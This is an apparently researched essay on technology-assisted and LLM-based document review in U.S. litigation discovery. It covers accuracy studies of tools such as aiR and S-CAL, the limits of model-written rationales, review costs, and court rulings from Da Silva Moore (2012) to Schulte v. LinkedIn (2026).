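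Grossman, Cormack and Baron (2024) warn in *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?* that slightly different prompts can produce very different answers from a language model, and they compare writing a prompt to choosing keywords as a skill. They also point out that responsiveness often depends on the names, dates and legal issues of a particular case, which a model's general knowledge doesn't cover.

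Other mistakes come from judging each document separately. An email that says only "Approved, go ahead" may be responsive because of an earlier message, but the model can't detect that unless the prompt includes that message. Older classifiers have the same problem. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2025 case study in which aiR did well on issues that called for close reading but less well on rules with several conditions, such as requiring a document to mention a certain company and also discuss a certain topic. The model's answers can also vary slightly from one run to the next. In Omrani and colleagues' prototype, reviewers' corrections had no effect unless somebody rewrote the criteria.

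### Why a rationale does not prove how the model decided

The reason a language model gives for marking a document responsive may not be the actual reason, though a lawyer will naturally read it that way. The model produces its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the prompt and the text so far. In Omrani and colleagues' prototype, the rationale comes before the score and can therefore affect it, but the rationale may leave out other things that affected the score. For example, the model might write "responsive, because the email discusses severance terms for the Dayton plant" when the sender's name made the difference.

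Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom worked for Relativity in 2024, acknowledge that these explanations "may be unfaithful" and may make reviewers rely too much on the software. By contrast, anyone can add up the weights of the simple classifier in the Dayton example and get the same score, although a lawyer would not find the sum very helpful as an explanation.

Citations are easier to check. A program can confirm that a quoted passage appears in the document, and a lawyer can judge whether it supports the model's decision. Neither check shows that the passage caused the decision. One way to investigate that is to delete the passage and run the model again. If the decision stays the same, the passage was not necessary for it, though it might still have contributed.

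Rationales are still useful for finding mistakes. If a rationale relies on a false claim, the lawyers know that something is wrong, even when the call is correct. But a well-written rationale for a wrong call may convince the person checking it. Omrani and colleagues describe an experiment by Pai and colleagues in which experts compared explanations without knowing their source and preferred a language model's to a human expert's. That preference is not evidence that the model's explanations describe how it reached its calls.

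### How accurate language models have been

Omrani and colleagues ran their prototype during a real lawsuit with 133,638 documents. This is a vendor study, as Relativity was developing a commercial product at the time. Senior lawyers on the case coded a sample of 547 documents, and their decisions served as the answer key. GPT-4 had 96% recall and 60% precision, and the newer GPT-4 Turbo had 89% and 61%. The contract lawyers who did the first-level review had 55% recall and 91% precision.

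The senior lawyers could see both GPT-4's output and the contract lawyers' decisions when they made the answer key, so either could have influenced them. Where GPT-4 and the contract lawyers disagreed, the senior lawyers sided with each about half the time. The published figures also imply that about 45% of the documents the contract lawyers had reviewed were responsive, an unusually high share. High precision is much easier to get in such a collection than in one where only a few percent are responsive. Omrani and colleagues did not compare GPT-4 with an established TAR system.

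That omission was one of Grossman, Cormack and Baron's main complaints. They reviewed the published evidence in November 2024 and found no study in which a language model improved on the best existing TAR. Pai and colleagues had used a set made up almost entirely of documents that earlier researchers had judged relevant. Wei and colleagues found that a language model with extra training on coded documents did about as well as logistic regression, a long-established classifier. Grossman, Cormack and Baron wanted tests on the TREC collections first and then on new ones, since the TREC collections might be in a model's training text.

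In June 2026, Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave LLP published a comparison of aiR and active learning on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document was responsive if it showed that someone had followed, broken or recklessly ignored U.S. rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Twenty-four people spent 1,123 hours on the active-learning review, and one lawyer spent 18 hours on the aiR review. In a random sample of 1,000 documents, an expert marked 73 as responsive. aiR had found 64 of these (87.7%), and the active-learning review had found 47 (64.4%). aiR's precision was lower, at 28.6% against 39.2%.

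In a post on Relativity's blog, *Results Are In*, Keeling describes the study as independent. Relativity sells the product that performed best in the study, and it distributes the study with *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, an advertisement that promotes a 98% reduction in review hours.

After the expert had finished coding, the researchers showed him aiR's rationales and citations for documents that he had marked not responsive. According to Cameron, he changed ten to responsive and six to borderline. If those ten changes were right, he had originally found 73 of 83 responsive documents, or 88%, about the same as aiR's recall. But the researchers did not test whether he would also change documents that he had marked responsive after reading aiR's reasoning, and no second expert checked the changes he made. Cameron concludes that nobody can tell whether the expert was correcting real mistakes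 or had merely been persuaded.

Redgrave gave Cormack and Grossman its data, and they found a more basic problem with the comparison. A document counted as found by active learning only if the software ranked it highly enough and a contract lawyer then marked it responsive, while aiR needed only the software's decision. The contract lawyers had also read the request differently from the expert. They rejected about a third of the documents he considered responsive, and he rejected 61% of those they had accepted. Cormack and Grossman recalculated recall with the same final step for both systems.

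| Who makes the final call | aiR recall | Active-learning recall |
|---|---|---|
| As Redgrave reported it | 87.7% (software) | 64.4% (contract lawyers) |
| Contract lawyers for both | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| Software for both | 87.7% | 97.2% |

The 97.2% figure is less impressive than it looks because it counts all 34,409 documents that the active-learning system selected for review. Those documents made up 76% of the collection, and only about 9% of them would have been responsive. Cormack and Grossman accept that using the system this way would probably be disproportionate.

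Their stronger evidence comes from S-CAL, which they trained on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions. Its results were within the margin of error of aiR's, both with and without the documents that aiR had marked as marginal. Reading 2,000 documents at the common pace of 30 to 100 an hour takes about 20 to 67 hours. That is more than the 18 hours for aiR, but contract lawyers can do it. Once the software has converted the documents into numbers, which takes less than an hour, S-CAL needs eight seconds on an ordinary computer.

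S-CAL is Cormack and Grossman's own method, and they ran it after the fact. aiR also scored higher on some measures. With marginal documents excluded, aiR and the expert both marked 42% of the documents that either one marked responsive, compared with 36% for S-CAL and the expert and 32% for the contract lawyers and the expert. Cormack and Grossman consider the differences between the systems too small to matter in practice.

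In the best current evidence, which covers only one case, a language model performed about as well as good older software. Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential, and the opioid litigation received so much press coverage that a model might have learned some of the facts in training. The older systems are also easier to adjust. S-CAL users can choose any balance between recall and precision, but aiR had only two workable settings.

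More expensive models are not necessarily better. DecoverAI, which sells discovery software, tested nine models on 100 documents in June 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* reports that the most expensive model came second to last. The cheapest cost one sixty-eighth as much, and its F1 score was only 0.075 below the winner's. Because the test was so small, different decisions on a few documents could change the ranking.

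### What review costs per document

In Robinson's *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026), most respondents who could name prices put generative AI review below review by lawyers. The survey drew 47 responses between August and November 2026, and respondents chose from price ranges. Of the 23 who gave a per-document price for both generative AI review and on-site lawyers, 18 chose a range for AI entirely below the one for lawyers. For three more, the two ranges met at 50 cents, and the other two answers were too close to rank. Compared with remote lawyers, AI was clearly cheaper in 15 of 24 answers. Nobody put AI in a higher range than lawyers.

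Respondents reported these prices themselves, and some work for companies connected with the survey. Robinson, who runs the publication behind it, is also chief marketing officer of HaystackID, which sells both kinds of review. The prices may leave out human quality checks and the handling of files that the software can't read. Cormack and Grossman could not calculate the cost of the aiR review because Relativity would not tell them how much use a subscription covers or what it charges for extra use.

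A lower price per document doesn't always mean a lower bill, because a language model has to process every document, while reviewers who work down a ranking can stop early. At 50 cents a document, running a model on the 322,524 documents in *Lawson* would cost about $161,000. Spirit's contract lawyers, who read only part of the set, cost about $172,000, or $2.24 for each document they read. The model would save little at that price but a lot at 10 cents. The saving would also grow with the number of responsive documents, because the lawyers would have to read more while the model's cost stayed the same.

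### How much people still read

With predictive coding, people read a few thousand documents to train and test the software, and then usually read the documents above the cutoff. MSL planned to review only 1.3% of its documents after training. The share that people read varies much more when they work down a ranking. Reviewers read 24% of the set in *Lawson* and 76% in the Redgrave study. In all three reviews, the plan was for a person to look at each document before the other side received it.

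Generative AI review can leave out that step. In an antitrust case against LinkedIn, the company planned to have aiR make the final decision on whether 204,444 documents were responsive, while people checked samples from each category. A federal magistrate judge declined to restrict this plan in June 2026. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest testing a prompt on a sample of 1,000 documents, which would be about 0.5% of that collection. Lawyers may still read many of the documents that aiR marks as responsive, because they need to find the privileged ones. They will normally see a document that it marks as not responsive only if it is in a sample.

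## Da Silva Moore: the first court approval and its reasoning

Before 2012, lawyers who wanted to use predictive coding had no court decision to rely on, and many were waiting for one. Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in the federal trial court in Manhattan, addressed their hesitation in "Search, Forward", an article in the October 2011 issue of *Law Technology News*. He wrote that until a court ruled, lawyers would have to treat the article itself "as a sign of judicial approval". If anyone challenged the software in his courtroom, Peck would ask what the lawyers had done and why it had produced defensible results. He expected to care less about the science inside the vendor's "black box" than about whether recall and precision were reasonably high.

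The next month, another judge referred *Da Silva Moore* to him. Five women were suing the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL. They alleged that a "glass ceiling" kept women in entry-level jobs, and that MSL had dismissed, demoted or reassigned women unfairly when it reorganized in 2008. They also hoped to represent the firm's other female employees. In *Plaintiffs' Rule 72(a) Objection to the Magistrate's February 8, 2012 Discovery Rulings* (2012), they pointed out that discrimination plaintiffs depend largely on circumstantial evidence, nearly all of which the employer holds. If the software wrongly set aside an email, they would probably never learn it existed.

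At the first conference, in December 2011, MSL's lawyer complained that the plaintiffs were reluctant to let the firm use predictive coding on about three million emails. Peck replied, "You must have thought you died and went to Heaven," referring to the case coming before him, and told both sides to read his article. He also warned MSL that it would have to show the plaintiffs its seed set, including the documents it had marked as not responsive, so that they could object if it was training the software badly.

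In January, MSL offered to stop at the 40,000 top-ranked emails, at a cost of $200,000. Peck called this a "pig in a poke", something bought unseen, because nobody yet knew how many important emails would rank below the cutoff. He would not consider the cost without the results. According to the plaintiffs, MSL later estimated that 1.5% of roughly 2.5 million emails were relevant, or 37,500. By that estimate, a cutoff of 40,000 would have caught every relevant email only if almost all the emails above it were relevant.

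### What the plaintiffs had agreed to

MSL wanted to use predictive coding, and Judge Peck allowed it to. Many accounts wrongly say that he required it. *Judge Carter Upholds Judge Peck in Da Silva Moore Case* (2012), a blog post, says his order "compelled the parties to use" predictive coding. Peck corrected the error himself in the first footnote of his opinion, where he wrote that the parties had agreed to use the software but disagreed about how.

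The plaintiffs disputed that too, with some justification. Peck recounted in a later *Opinion and Order* (2012) that the plaintiffs had submitted their own predictive coding protocol in January. Their consultant, Paul Neale of DOAR Litigation Consulting, told the court that they had "not taken issue with the use of predictive coding". Five days after the February hearing, DOAR issued a press release in which it celebrated the first federal case where the court and both parties would adopt the technology, and promised that the process would be transparent enough for the plaintiffs to check its reliability.

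The plaintiffs had accepted predictive coding in general, but Peck imposed MSL's protocol on them. They signed it only after he had largely rejected theirs, and they added a paragraph objecting to it "in its entirety". In *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Rule 72(a) Objection*, their lawyers, Wipper, Heisler, Wittels and colleagues (2012), said that the plaintiffs' consent had always depended on proper safeguards. They warned that future litigants would refuse even to discuss predictive coding if judges treated cooperation as a waiver of every objection.

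### The protocol, step by step

The protocol covered the archived email of about thirty people, including MSL's president, most of its human resources staff and some managing directors. The plaintiffs also wanted the emails of seven other men, to compare the men's duties with their own. Peck left those emails out of the software's search because he thought the plaintiffs could get that information by questioning the men under oath.

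MSL's lawyers began by reading a random sample of 2,399 emails from the whole collection. They chose that size to estimate the share of relevant emails, meaning those responsive to the plaintiffs' requests, to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. They coded each email for relevance and, where it applied, for issues such as compensation, promotion and pregnancy. The sample provided a baseline for calculating recall and precision, and its emails also became training examples.

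To build the rest of the seed set, MSL's senior lawyers ran keyword searches, such as "training" together with Da Silva Moore's name, and coded the top fifty hits from each. The plaintiffs also supplied keywords, and MSL agreed to code 4,000 emails drawn at random from the hits for those keywords. MSL added documents from more targeted searches too, including several thousand newsletters and periodicals that it had marked as irrelevant in bulk. It had to explain to the plaintiffs how it had identified these.

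The software then used the seed set to look for similar emails in the whole collection. In each training round, MSL's lawyers would read at least 500 of its suggestions, including every email it ranked as highly relevant, or "hot". They would correct the coding and run the software again. The plan was for seven rounds, but MSL could stop early if the number of emails predicted to be relevant changed by less than 5% from one round to the next and the software found no new emails that it predicted to be hot.

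This stopping rule measured whether the software's predictions had stabilized, not whether they were correct. If it predicted 50,000 relevant emails in one round and 51,000 in the next, the change would be only 2%, even if both lists missed the same subject entirely. The written rule also compared only the totals, so if 5,000 emails dropped off the list and 5,000 others replaced them, the change would count as zero. At the February hearing, MSL's side said of the 5% figure, "That was a number that we picked. There is no science to it." Peck accepted the plan but did not treat seven rounds as a maximum. If the software was still "doing weird things" after that, he could order as many more as needed.

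After training, MSL's lawyers would read a second random sample of 2,399 emails, this time from those the software had classified as irrelevant. The plaintiffs would have five days to object to the results. If they did, MSL could delay its final review until the two sides or the court resolved the objections.

In the final review, lawyers would read every email that the software predicted to be relevant and produce those that were relevant and not privileged. MSL's figure of 40,000 was no longer a fixed limit, but if the software returned more emails than that, MSL could ask Peck to limit the review or make the plaintiffs pay for the excess. Unless he agreed to a limit, the software's decision was final only for the emails it excluded.

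Throughout training and testing, MSL had to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged email its lawyers read and how they had coded it. This included irrelevant emails, which the plaintiffs had to return afterward. The plaintiffs could dispute any coding decision, first with MSL and then before Peck. In an ordinary review, the requesting party never sees the rejected documents, so it cannot tell what the other side counted as relevant. Here the plaintiffs could see what MSL's lawyers counted as relevant, though they would see only the sample of the emails that the software rejected at the end.

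### Peck's reasoning

Peck approved the protocol from the bench on February 8, 2012, and explained his reasoning in a written opinion on February 24. The plaintiffs had filed their objections on February 22, and much of the opinion responds to them.

The plaintiffs had argued that Peck was giving MSL's lawyers "cover" to certify a production as complete when it was not. Peck answered that no lawyer, using any search method, could honestly certify that a production from more than three million emails was complete. Rule 26(g) did not require this either, because the words "complete and correct" apply only to initial disclosures and not to responses like MSL's. A strict standard makes sense for initial disclosures because a party generally can't later use what it left out of them.

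Peck clearly had the better reading of the rule, but that reading establishes only that an incomplete production can be lawful, not that this search would be reasonable. The plaintiffs' worry that approval would give lawyers cover also doesn't depend on their misreading. A lawyer who follows a protocol that a judge approved in advance can cite that approval if anyone later calls the inquiry unreasonable.

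The plaintiffs also relied on Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and on *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision about expert testimony. Together these require the trial judge to keep unreliable expert evidence from the jury. Peck held that they did not apply to a search for documents, because MSL was not going to offer its emails at trial as the result of a scientific process. An email's admissibility would depend on the email itself, for example on whether it was hearsay, and not on how MSL had found it.

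That is right about the emails, but the plaintiffs also wanted Peck to have proper evidence when he decided whether a technical method was good enough. They could cite respected judges for this. In a 2008 case about keyword searches, Magistrate Judge John Facciola wrote that the subject was beyond a layman's understanding and called for evidence that would meet Rule 702. Peck had quoted him with apparent approval in 2009. In *Da Silva Moore*, employees of the software vendor spoke for MSL's method and Neale spoke for the plaintiffs, but nobody put them under oath or cross-examined them. In a Chicago case about competing search methods that winter, the magistrate judge required expert reports and planned a hearing of at least two days.

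Peck replied that the plaintiffs had never asked him to swear the experts in, and that he would have done so if they had. This weakens their complaint about procedure, but the evidence is still missing. A judge can ask for a sworn statement of how well a method works without applying *Daubert*.

He then compared predictive coding with the alternatives. Having lawyers read every document would cost too much, and keyword searches missed a lot while returning many irrelevant documents. He cited the studies by Blair and Maron, Roitblat and colleagues, and Grossman and Cormack, and called it a myth that manual review was the "gold standard". He wrote that a requesting party who objected to the software should be asked what it would use instead.

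In this case the plaintiffs' alternative was also predictive coding. They had proposed two training rounds of 16,555 documents each, while MSL proposed up to seven rounds of at least 500. Neither the faults of manual review nor the studies helped in choosing between those plans. The plaintiffs attacked some of the studies unfairly, but they were right that the two processes Grossman and Cormack had compared with manual review were not MSL's. As Wipper and colleagues put it, Peck had mostly discussed computer-assisted review in general, when the real question was whether this protocol would work.

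Finally, Peck wrote that the federal rules do not require perfection. At the hearing he had described the aim as doing "significantly better than the alternatives without nearly as much cost". He tied this to Rule 1, which calls for just, speedy and inexpensive decisions, and to proportionality. The standard is sensible for any search, but it does not establish whether a process must find 80% of the relevant documents or only 30%.

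He listed five factors that made predictive coding appropriate in this case:

1. the parties' agreement
2. the vast amount of material, over three million documents
3. the superiority of computer-assisted review to manual review and keyword searches
4. the need for cost effectiveness and proportionality
5. the transparent process that MSL proposed

The volume of documents and the cost of review were reasons to want a cheaper method, but had no bearing on whether this one worked. The parties' agreement was partial at best, and the claim of superiority rested on evidence from other software and other documents. Of the five reasons, transparency did the most to protect the plaintiffs. Peck acknowledged that it had made approval easier, and that some experienced lawyers would not have shared as much as MSL did. None of the five reasons was a measurement of recall, which Peck had said in "Search,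 Forward" he would want to know about. That measurement was not yet possible because MSL had not finished training the software.

Peck approved computer-assisted review only "in appropriate cases", and he did not endorse any vendor or require anyone else to copy the protocol. But he told lawyers that they no longer had to worry about being the "guinea pig".

### No pass mark

The plaintiffs' best objection was that the protocol required MSL to draw and read a sample of the discards but did not say what result would count as failure. They asked whether it would be acceptable if MSL's lawyers found 20 relevant emails among the 2,399 in the sample. Taken at face value, that result would mean about 20,500 relevant emails among the discards, more than half of the 37,500 that MSL expected in the whole collection.

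Peck thought it too early to set a pass mark. He first wanted to know how many relevant emails MSL would produce and at what cost, and whether the case would grow to include other women. The content of the missed emails would also matter. One "smoking gun" might be reason enough to retrain the software, while several emails that repeated what the plaintiffs already had might not matter at all. The plaintiffs did not acknowledge that Peck had, for the same reason, refused to let MSL fix its cutoff at 40,000 before anyone had seen the results.

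A party that agrees to a target in advance cannot lower it after seeing its own results. Neale argued that you set the rules before you play the game. By the time the sample came in, MSL would have paid for all the training, and Peck would have to weigh the cost of starting again against missed emails that nobody had read. The parties could have agreed on a provisional target and let Peck adjust it for good reason, which would have met most of his concerns.

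The plaintiffs also asked for a larger sample of at least 16,555 discarded emails. They said that MSL had first accepted this number, then cut it to 2,399 without giving a reason. They claimed that 2,399 was too few to give a useful estimate of recall, which is a statistical question and harder to judge than the cost. At MSL's own estimate of $5 a document, the larger sample would have cost about $83,000 instead of $12,000. The difference is substantial, but MSL already expected to spend about $350,000 on electronic discovery before the final review.

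Some of the claims Wipper and colleagues made about reliability were weaker. They told the court that MSL's method could miss 65% of the relevant documents, a figure taken from a draft report on the 2011 TREC exercise, in which the vendor's technology had an average recall of 35%. That exercise used different documents and requests, so its result can't be used to predict how MSL's lawyers would do with theirs. It does show that the technology could perform badly, and MSL had offered no measurement of its own to counter it.

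Neale made a stronger point at the hearing about the vendor's patent. He said it described training the software until the system indicated it was ready, and reviewing 10% to 35% of the collection, which here would have been roughly 300,000 to a million documents. MSL's lawyer replied that the firm was not prepared to review a million documents in this case, so it had worked out a modified process with the vendor. Proportionality allows a party to save money in this way, but evidence that the full process works does not show that the cheaper one does.

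### Carter's ruling

The plaintiffs took their objections to Andrew Carter, the district judge in charge of the case. On an issue like this, a district judge can overturn a magistrate judge's ruling only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. Carter upheld Peck's ruling in late April 2012 (*Opinion & Order*).

Carter called the attack on the software's reliability premature and speculative. "There simply is no review tool that guarantees perfection," he wrote, and manual review also had errors and inconsistencies. He considered the lack of a formal hearing a minor issue because Peck could hold one later if the method seemed to be failing. He also thought it did not matter whether the plaintiffs had consented, because the protocol contained "standards for measuring the reliability of the process" and the plaintiffs would take part in carrying it out.

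This last answer met only half of the plaintiffs' objection. The protocol provided for measuring the results, but they had complained that nobody had said how good the results had to be. Carter also said it was hard to conclude that the software was less reliable than a keyword search. The plaintiffs had wanted MSL to show that the method worked, but Carter in effect asked them to show that it didn't, before there were any results they could use as evidence.

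Business lawyers were pleased. CCBJ, a journal for corporate counsel, quoted the general counsel of the medical-device maker Boston Scientific, who hoped for "a better, quicker, cheaper way" to find the documents that matter. CCBJ also cautioned that both decisions were preliminary and that the plaintiffs could still challenge the final production.

That chance depended on MSL finishing the protocol, and progress was slow. On May 7, the two sides argued before Peck about a single email in which an employee who was not a plaintiff asked when she would be considered for a raise. Peck warned that if MSL coded such marginal emails as relevant, the software would look for more like them and might rank them near the top. *Da Silva Moore*, by the law firm K&L Gates, reports that the plaintiffs objected on May 21 to his rulings on the seed set.

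Peck had already suspended MSL's review and production of electronic documents on May 14, until Carter decided whether the lawsuit could expand to other employees, because MSL might otherwise have to do the work twice. Both judges had put off judging reliability until there were results to look at, but the parties were still arguing about the training examples when the work stopped.

### The attempt to remove Peck

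Meanwhile, the plaintiffs were trying to have Peck removed from the case. Federal law requires a judge to step aside if someone might reasonably question the judge's impartiality, even if the judge is not biased. In the *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Recusal or Disqualification* (2012), they collected his public remarks in favor of predictive coding. He had repeated the "died and went to Heaven" line at two events in January. At one of them, he said the plaintiffs had accepted the software "whether because of that comment or otherwise". Peck answered "No doubt" when the moderator suggested that their alternative was to ask him to recuse himself.

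He had also appeared on panels about predictive coding with Ralph Losey, a lawyer at the firm defending MSL, and had cited Losey's writing in his opinion. Recommind, the company that made MSL's software, helped sponsor a conference where they both spoke.

Peck refused to step aside in June, in a 56-page ruling. He said he had never discussed the case with Losey and had taken no money from Recommind, which was one of 39 sponsors of that conference and had not sponsored his panels. The plaintiffs had known his views since December and had heard in January that he knew Losey "very well", yet they did not ask for his recusal until late March, after they had lost. He also argued that if he had only wanted to be the first judge to approve predictive coding, he could have approved the plaintiffs' protocol.

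That is a good answer to the charge that he favored MSL, but it does less to address the plaintiffs' other suspicion, that a judge so keen on the technology would not look hard at the details. Peck dealt with their objections one by one in his opinion, but he put more effort into the case for computer-assisted review than into the numbers in MSL's plan. The plaintiffs appealed to Carter again, and K&L Gates reported that on November 8, 2012, Carter ruled that Peck's decision "was not influenced by bias, nor did it create any appearance of bias".

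## How permission became the default, 2012 to 2026

On April 23, 2012, three days before Carter upheld Peck's ruling in *Da Silva Moore*, a state judge in Loudoun County, Virginia, let a defendant in *Global Aerospace v. Landow* use predictive coding over its opponents' objections. The *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs had accepted the technology in general, but these opponents wanted people to read the documents, so the judge had to decide whether one party could use the software without the other's consent. Judges soon had to decide whether they could force a party to use it, and they mostly left the choice of method to the side doing the search.

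### Permission over an objection

The case arose from the collapse of three hangars at the Dulles Jet Center in a snowstorm in February 2010. Aircraft owners and their insurers sued the Landow companies, which had built and owned the hangars. Jones Day, in *Predictive Coding* (2012), called it an unlikely setting for a groundbreaking decision, because the courthouse did not allow electronic filing and dealt mostly with the troubles of ordinary citizens. (The firm represented one of the objecting parties.)

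Landow Aviation's lawyers estimated in their April 2012 *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Protective Order* that the company had more than two million documents. They predicted that having people read them all would take 20,000 hours, cost $2 million and find about 60% of the relevant ones, while keyword searches would find about 20% and predictive coding at least 75%. The lawyers based these percentages on Blair and Maron's study and Grossman and Cormack's, which used other document collections, and the results for software came from two hand-picked teams.

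But Landow, unlike MSL, proposed a minimum recall of 75%. It would sample both the documents the software selected and those it rejected, and would continue the process if recall was below that level. Its lawyers pointed out that nobody had ever made a party sample the documents that human reviewers had rejected.

Global Aerospace's *Opposition of Plaintiffs* described document production as a simple job in which lawyers talk to the client, find the likely files, review them and hand over the responsive documents. The plaintiffs objected that the software would by design miss a quarter of the responsive documents. That objection works only if human reviewers would miss much less, and Landow had cited evidence that they wouldn't.

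The lawyers had a better argument about the size of the collection. Landow had copied every file from every computer, although by its own account only seven employees had worked on the project, including a receptionist at the construction trailer. The lawyers argued that reading those seven people's files was manageable. If so, Landow could have saved much of the money by collecting less.

The judge's one-paragraph order, reproduced in K&L Gates' *Virginia State Court Judge Allows Defendants to Use Predictive Coding*, gives no reasons. It lets Landow use predictive coding and leaves the other parties free to object later to the completeness of the production.

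The software worked about as well as Landow had promised. Stephenson (2013) reports in *Loudoun judge approves predictive coding results* that Landow's lawyers first cut the collection to 1.3 million documents and coded 5,000 random ones to train the software, which narrowed the rest to about 173,000. Thomas Gricks, who represented Landow, reported a "validation rate" of 81%, which he compared with a rate just under 60% for human review, so he presumably meant recall. He roughly estimated the savings at $500,000 to $800,000, well under the nearly $2 million that the motion had implied.

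### Whether a court can require it

In *Kleen Products*, a Chicago case, the parties requesting documents wanted the newer technology. These plaintiffs accused makers of containerboard, the material used in cardboard boxes, of fixing prices. The manufacturers were searching their records with keywords, and the plaintiffs wanted them to use software that searched by concept instead. The plaintiffs claimed that the keywords would probably find less than 25% of the responsive documents, while their method would find more than 70% at no greater cost (Nolan, 2012, *Kleen Products LLC et al v. Packaging Corporation of America et al*). The manufacturers answered that consultants had refined the keywords over several months and tested them by sampling.

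Magistrate Judge Nan Nolan heard witnesses from both sides for two days in February and March 2012. At the end of the second day, she said responding parties are best placed to choose their own methods, and urged the two sides to improve the keyword search without scrapping it. They negotiated for five more months. In the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulation and Order Relating to ESI Search* (2012), the plaintiffs withdrew their demand that the manufacturers switch methods for the documents already at issue, and promised not to revive it for any request they served before October 2013. They kept the right to object to the search terms, the choice of employees and the statistical testing. Nolan therefore never ruled on whether she could order the switch.

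In October 2012, a Delaware judge told both sides in a case to use predictive coding or show why they shouldn't, though neither had asked for it. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster gave the order after hearing arguments on other matters in a dispute that followed the sale of the Hooters restaurant chain. He also told the parties to share one vendor, according to the transcript in K&L Gates' *Court Instructs Parties to Utilize Predictive Coding*. He expected the claims to generate a huge number of documents and did not want the parties "burning lots of hours with people reviewing".

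The order lasted less than seven months. K&L Gates' *For Good Cause Shown, Plaintiffs No Longer Required to Utilize Predictive Coding* reports that both sides agreed the plaintiffs would have too few relevant documents to justify the cost of predictive coding. In May 2013, Laster let the plaintiffs review their documents in the traditional way, while the defendants kept using the software.

In a case about its hip implants, Biomet ran keyword searches and applied predictive coding only to the results. The plaintiffs asked for the software to be run again on the original 19.5 million documents, according to CloudNine's *Plaintiffs’ Objections to Defendant’s Use of Keyword Search before Predictive Coding Rejected*. The judge refused in April 2013.

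Peck later cited *Kleen* and *Biomet* as cases in which courts had refused to force TAR on a responding party. Neither case quite fits, since Nolan made no ruling in *Kleen* and Biomet was already using TAR. Peck also noted that the responding parties in both cases had already spent more than $1 million on their searches. A judge might have decided differently if the question had come up before they had spent much.

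In a case before Peck, Pauline Hyles, a Black woman who worked for New York City's finance department, alleged that the city had demoted her, cut her pay and replaced her with a white man. Her lawyer wanted the city to use TAR. The city preferred keyword searches, partly because of the cost and partly because it doubted that the two sides could agree on a seed set. It had so far spent little or nothing on searching.

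In *Hyles v. City of New York et al*, Peck (2016) agreed with Hyles that TAR is generally cheaper, more efficient and better than keyword searching, though the city might save less than usual because its own salaried lawyers would do the review. He said he would have liked the city to use TAR, but he firmly refused to force it to do so, because a search has to be reasonable and proportional and need not use the best tool available. He thought that refusing to use TAR might one day be unreasonable, but he did not think it was yet. If Hyles could later show that the production was deficient, the city might have to search again.

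### Sedona Principle 6

Peck and Nolan both relied on Principle 6 of the Sedona Conference, a nonprofit institute whose working groups of judges, lawyers and other specialists write guidance on discovery. The principle is that responding parties are "best situated" to evaluate how to preserve and produce their own electronic records. Courts are free to ignore it because it is professional advice, not a rule of procedure.

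The reasoning behind it is sensible, since a company knows its own computer systems and how its employees write, and it usually pays for the search. But the company also benefits if a damaging email isn't found, so it may not want to find every document. The checks on that temptation are the lawyer's signature under Rule 26(g) and the chance that a judge will order a second search. Under Sedona's Principle 7, which Peck also cited in *Hyles*, the requesting party must show that the first search was inadequate.

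Principle 6 also meant that a judge who deferred to the responding party did not need to decide how well the software worked. Peck had argued in *Da Silva Moore* that computer-assisted review was better than the alternatives. In *Hyles*, he thought the city had chosen the inferior method, but this did not affect his ruling.

The Tax Court took a similar approach in *Dynamo Holdings* in 2014, when the Internal Revenue Service called predictive coding an "unproven technology". The judge disagreed, saying the technology industry now widely accepted it, but his main answer was that the court did not normally tell parties how to search. With paper records, he wrote, nobody would ask him to decide whether a paralegal or a senior attorney should do the review. If the agency could later show reason to believe the response was incomplete, it could file another motion.

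The comparison with paralegals is helpful but incomplete. A judge knows roughly what a paralegal can do and can expect a lawyer to supervise one, but may have no idea how much unfamiliar software misses unless someone measures the results.

In March 2015, Peck (2015) wrote in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al* that it was "black letter law", or settled law, that courts will permit TAR when the responding party wants it. The two mining companies had agreed to use TAR, so the ruling did not depend on this statement. Some of the rulings he cited were also agreements that a judge had signed, and another was Laster's order in the Hooters case. But he also cited several cases in which judges had allowed TAR despite opposition, and none in which a judge had rejected the technology itself.

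Peck also insisted that courts should not hold TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review. If they did, parties would avoid it for fear of spending more on arguments in court than they saved on review. Equal treatment was fair, but courts had rarely asked anyone to measure the older methods, so it could also mean not measuring TAR. Peck still suggested estimating recall and sampling the rejected documents at the end of a review, and the court adopted a validation protocol for *Rio Tinto* that September.

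A Chicago discrimination case shows how much discretion Principle 6 gives the party producing documents. In *Livingston v. City of Chicago*, the plaintiffs challenged the fire department's application process. LexBlog's *Federal Court Supports Discretion in Party Use of Technology Assisted Review* (2021) reports that the city collected about 1.5 million documents and used agreed search terms to reduce them to roughly 192,000 emails. The city planned to review those emails with Relativity's active learning software. The plaintiffs asked the court to require a particular method, but Kim denied the motion (*Livingston et al v. City of Chicago*, 2020). According to Reed Smith (2020), Kim cited Principle 6 and held that the city could run keyword searches first and did not have to negotiate a detailed TAR protocol in advance.

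Kim reasoned that the software "merely shuffles the order" of the documents and that human reviewers would mark everything the city produced. JD Supra points out that some documents would still go unread because the software had ranked them too low. The search terms had already removed about 87% of the collection before the ranking began, including any relevant emails that used different words. Yet *Livingston* and *Biomet* became the standard authorities for combining search terms with TAR. The magistrate judge in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* cited both in 2026, when she treated a language model as another form of TAR. According to ComplexDiscovery, she did not cite *Da Silva Moore*, *Rio Tinto* or *Hyles*.

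This deference has limits. According to K&L Gates (2016), a Pennsylvania federal court held in *First Niagara v. Folino*, ten days after *Hyles*, that a party's choice of search method is still subject to proportionality. Ahmadia and colleagues quote a 2021 New York ruling that let the producing party choose its method as long as the method was reasonable. They also cite a 2025 ruling on insulin prices in which the court again quoted Principle 6.

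### Parties that changed their method midway

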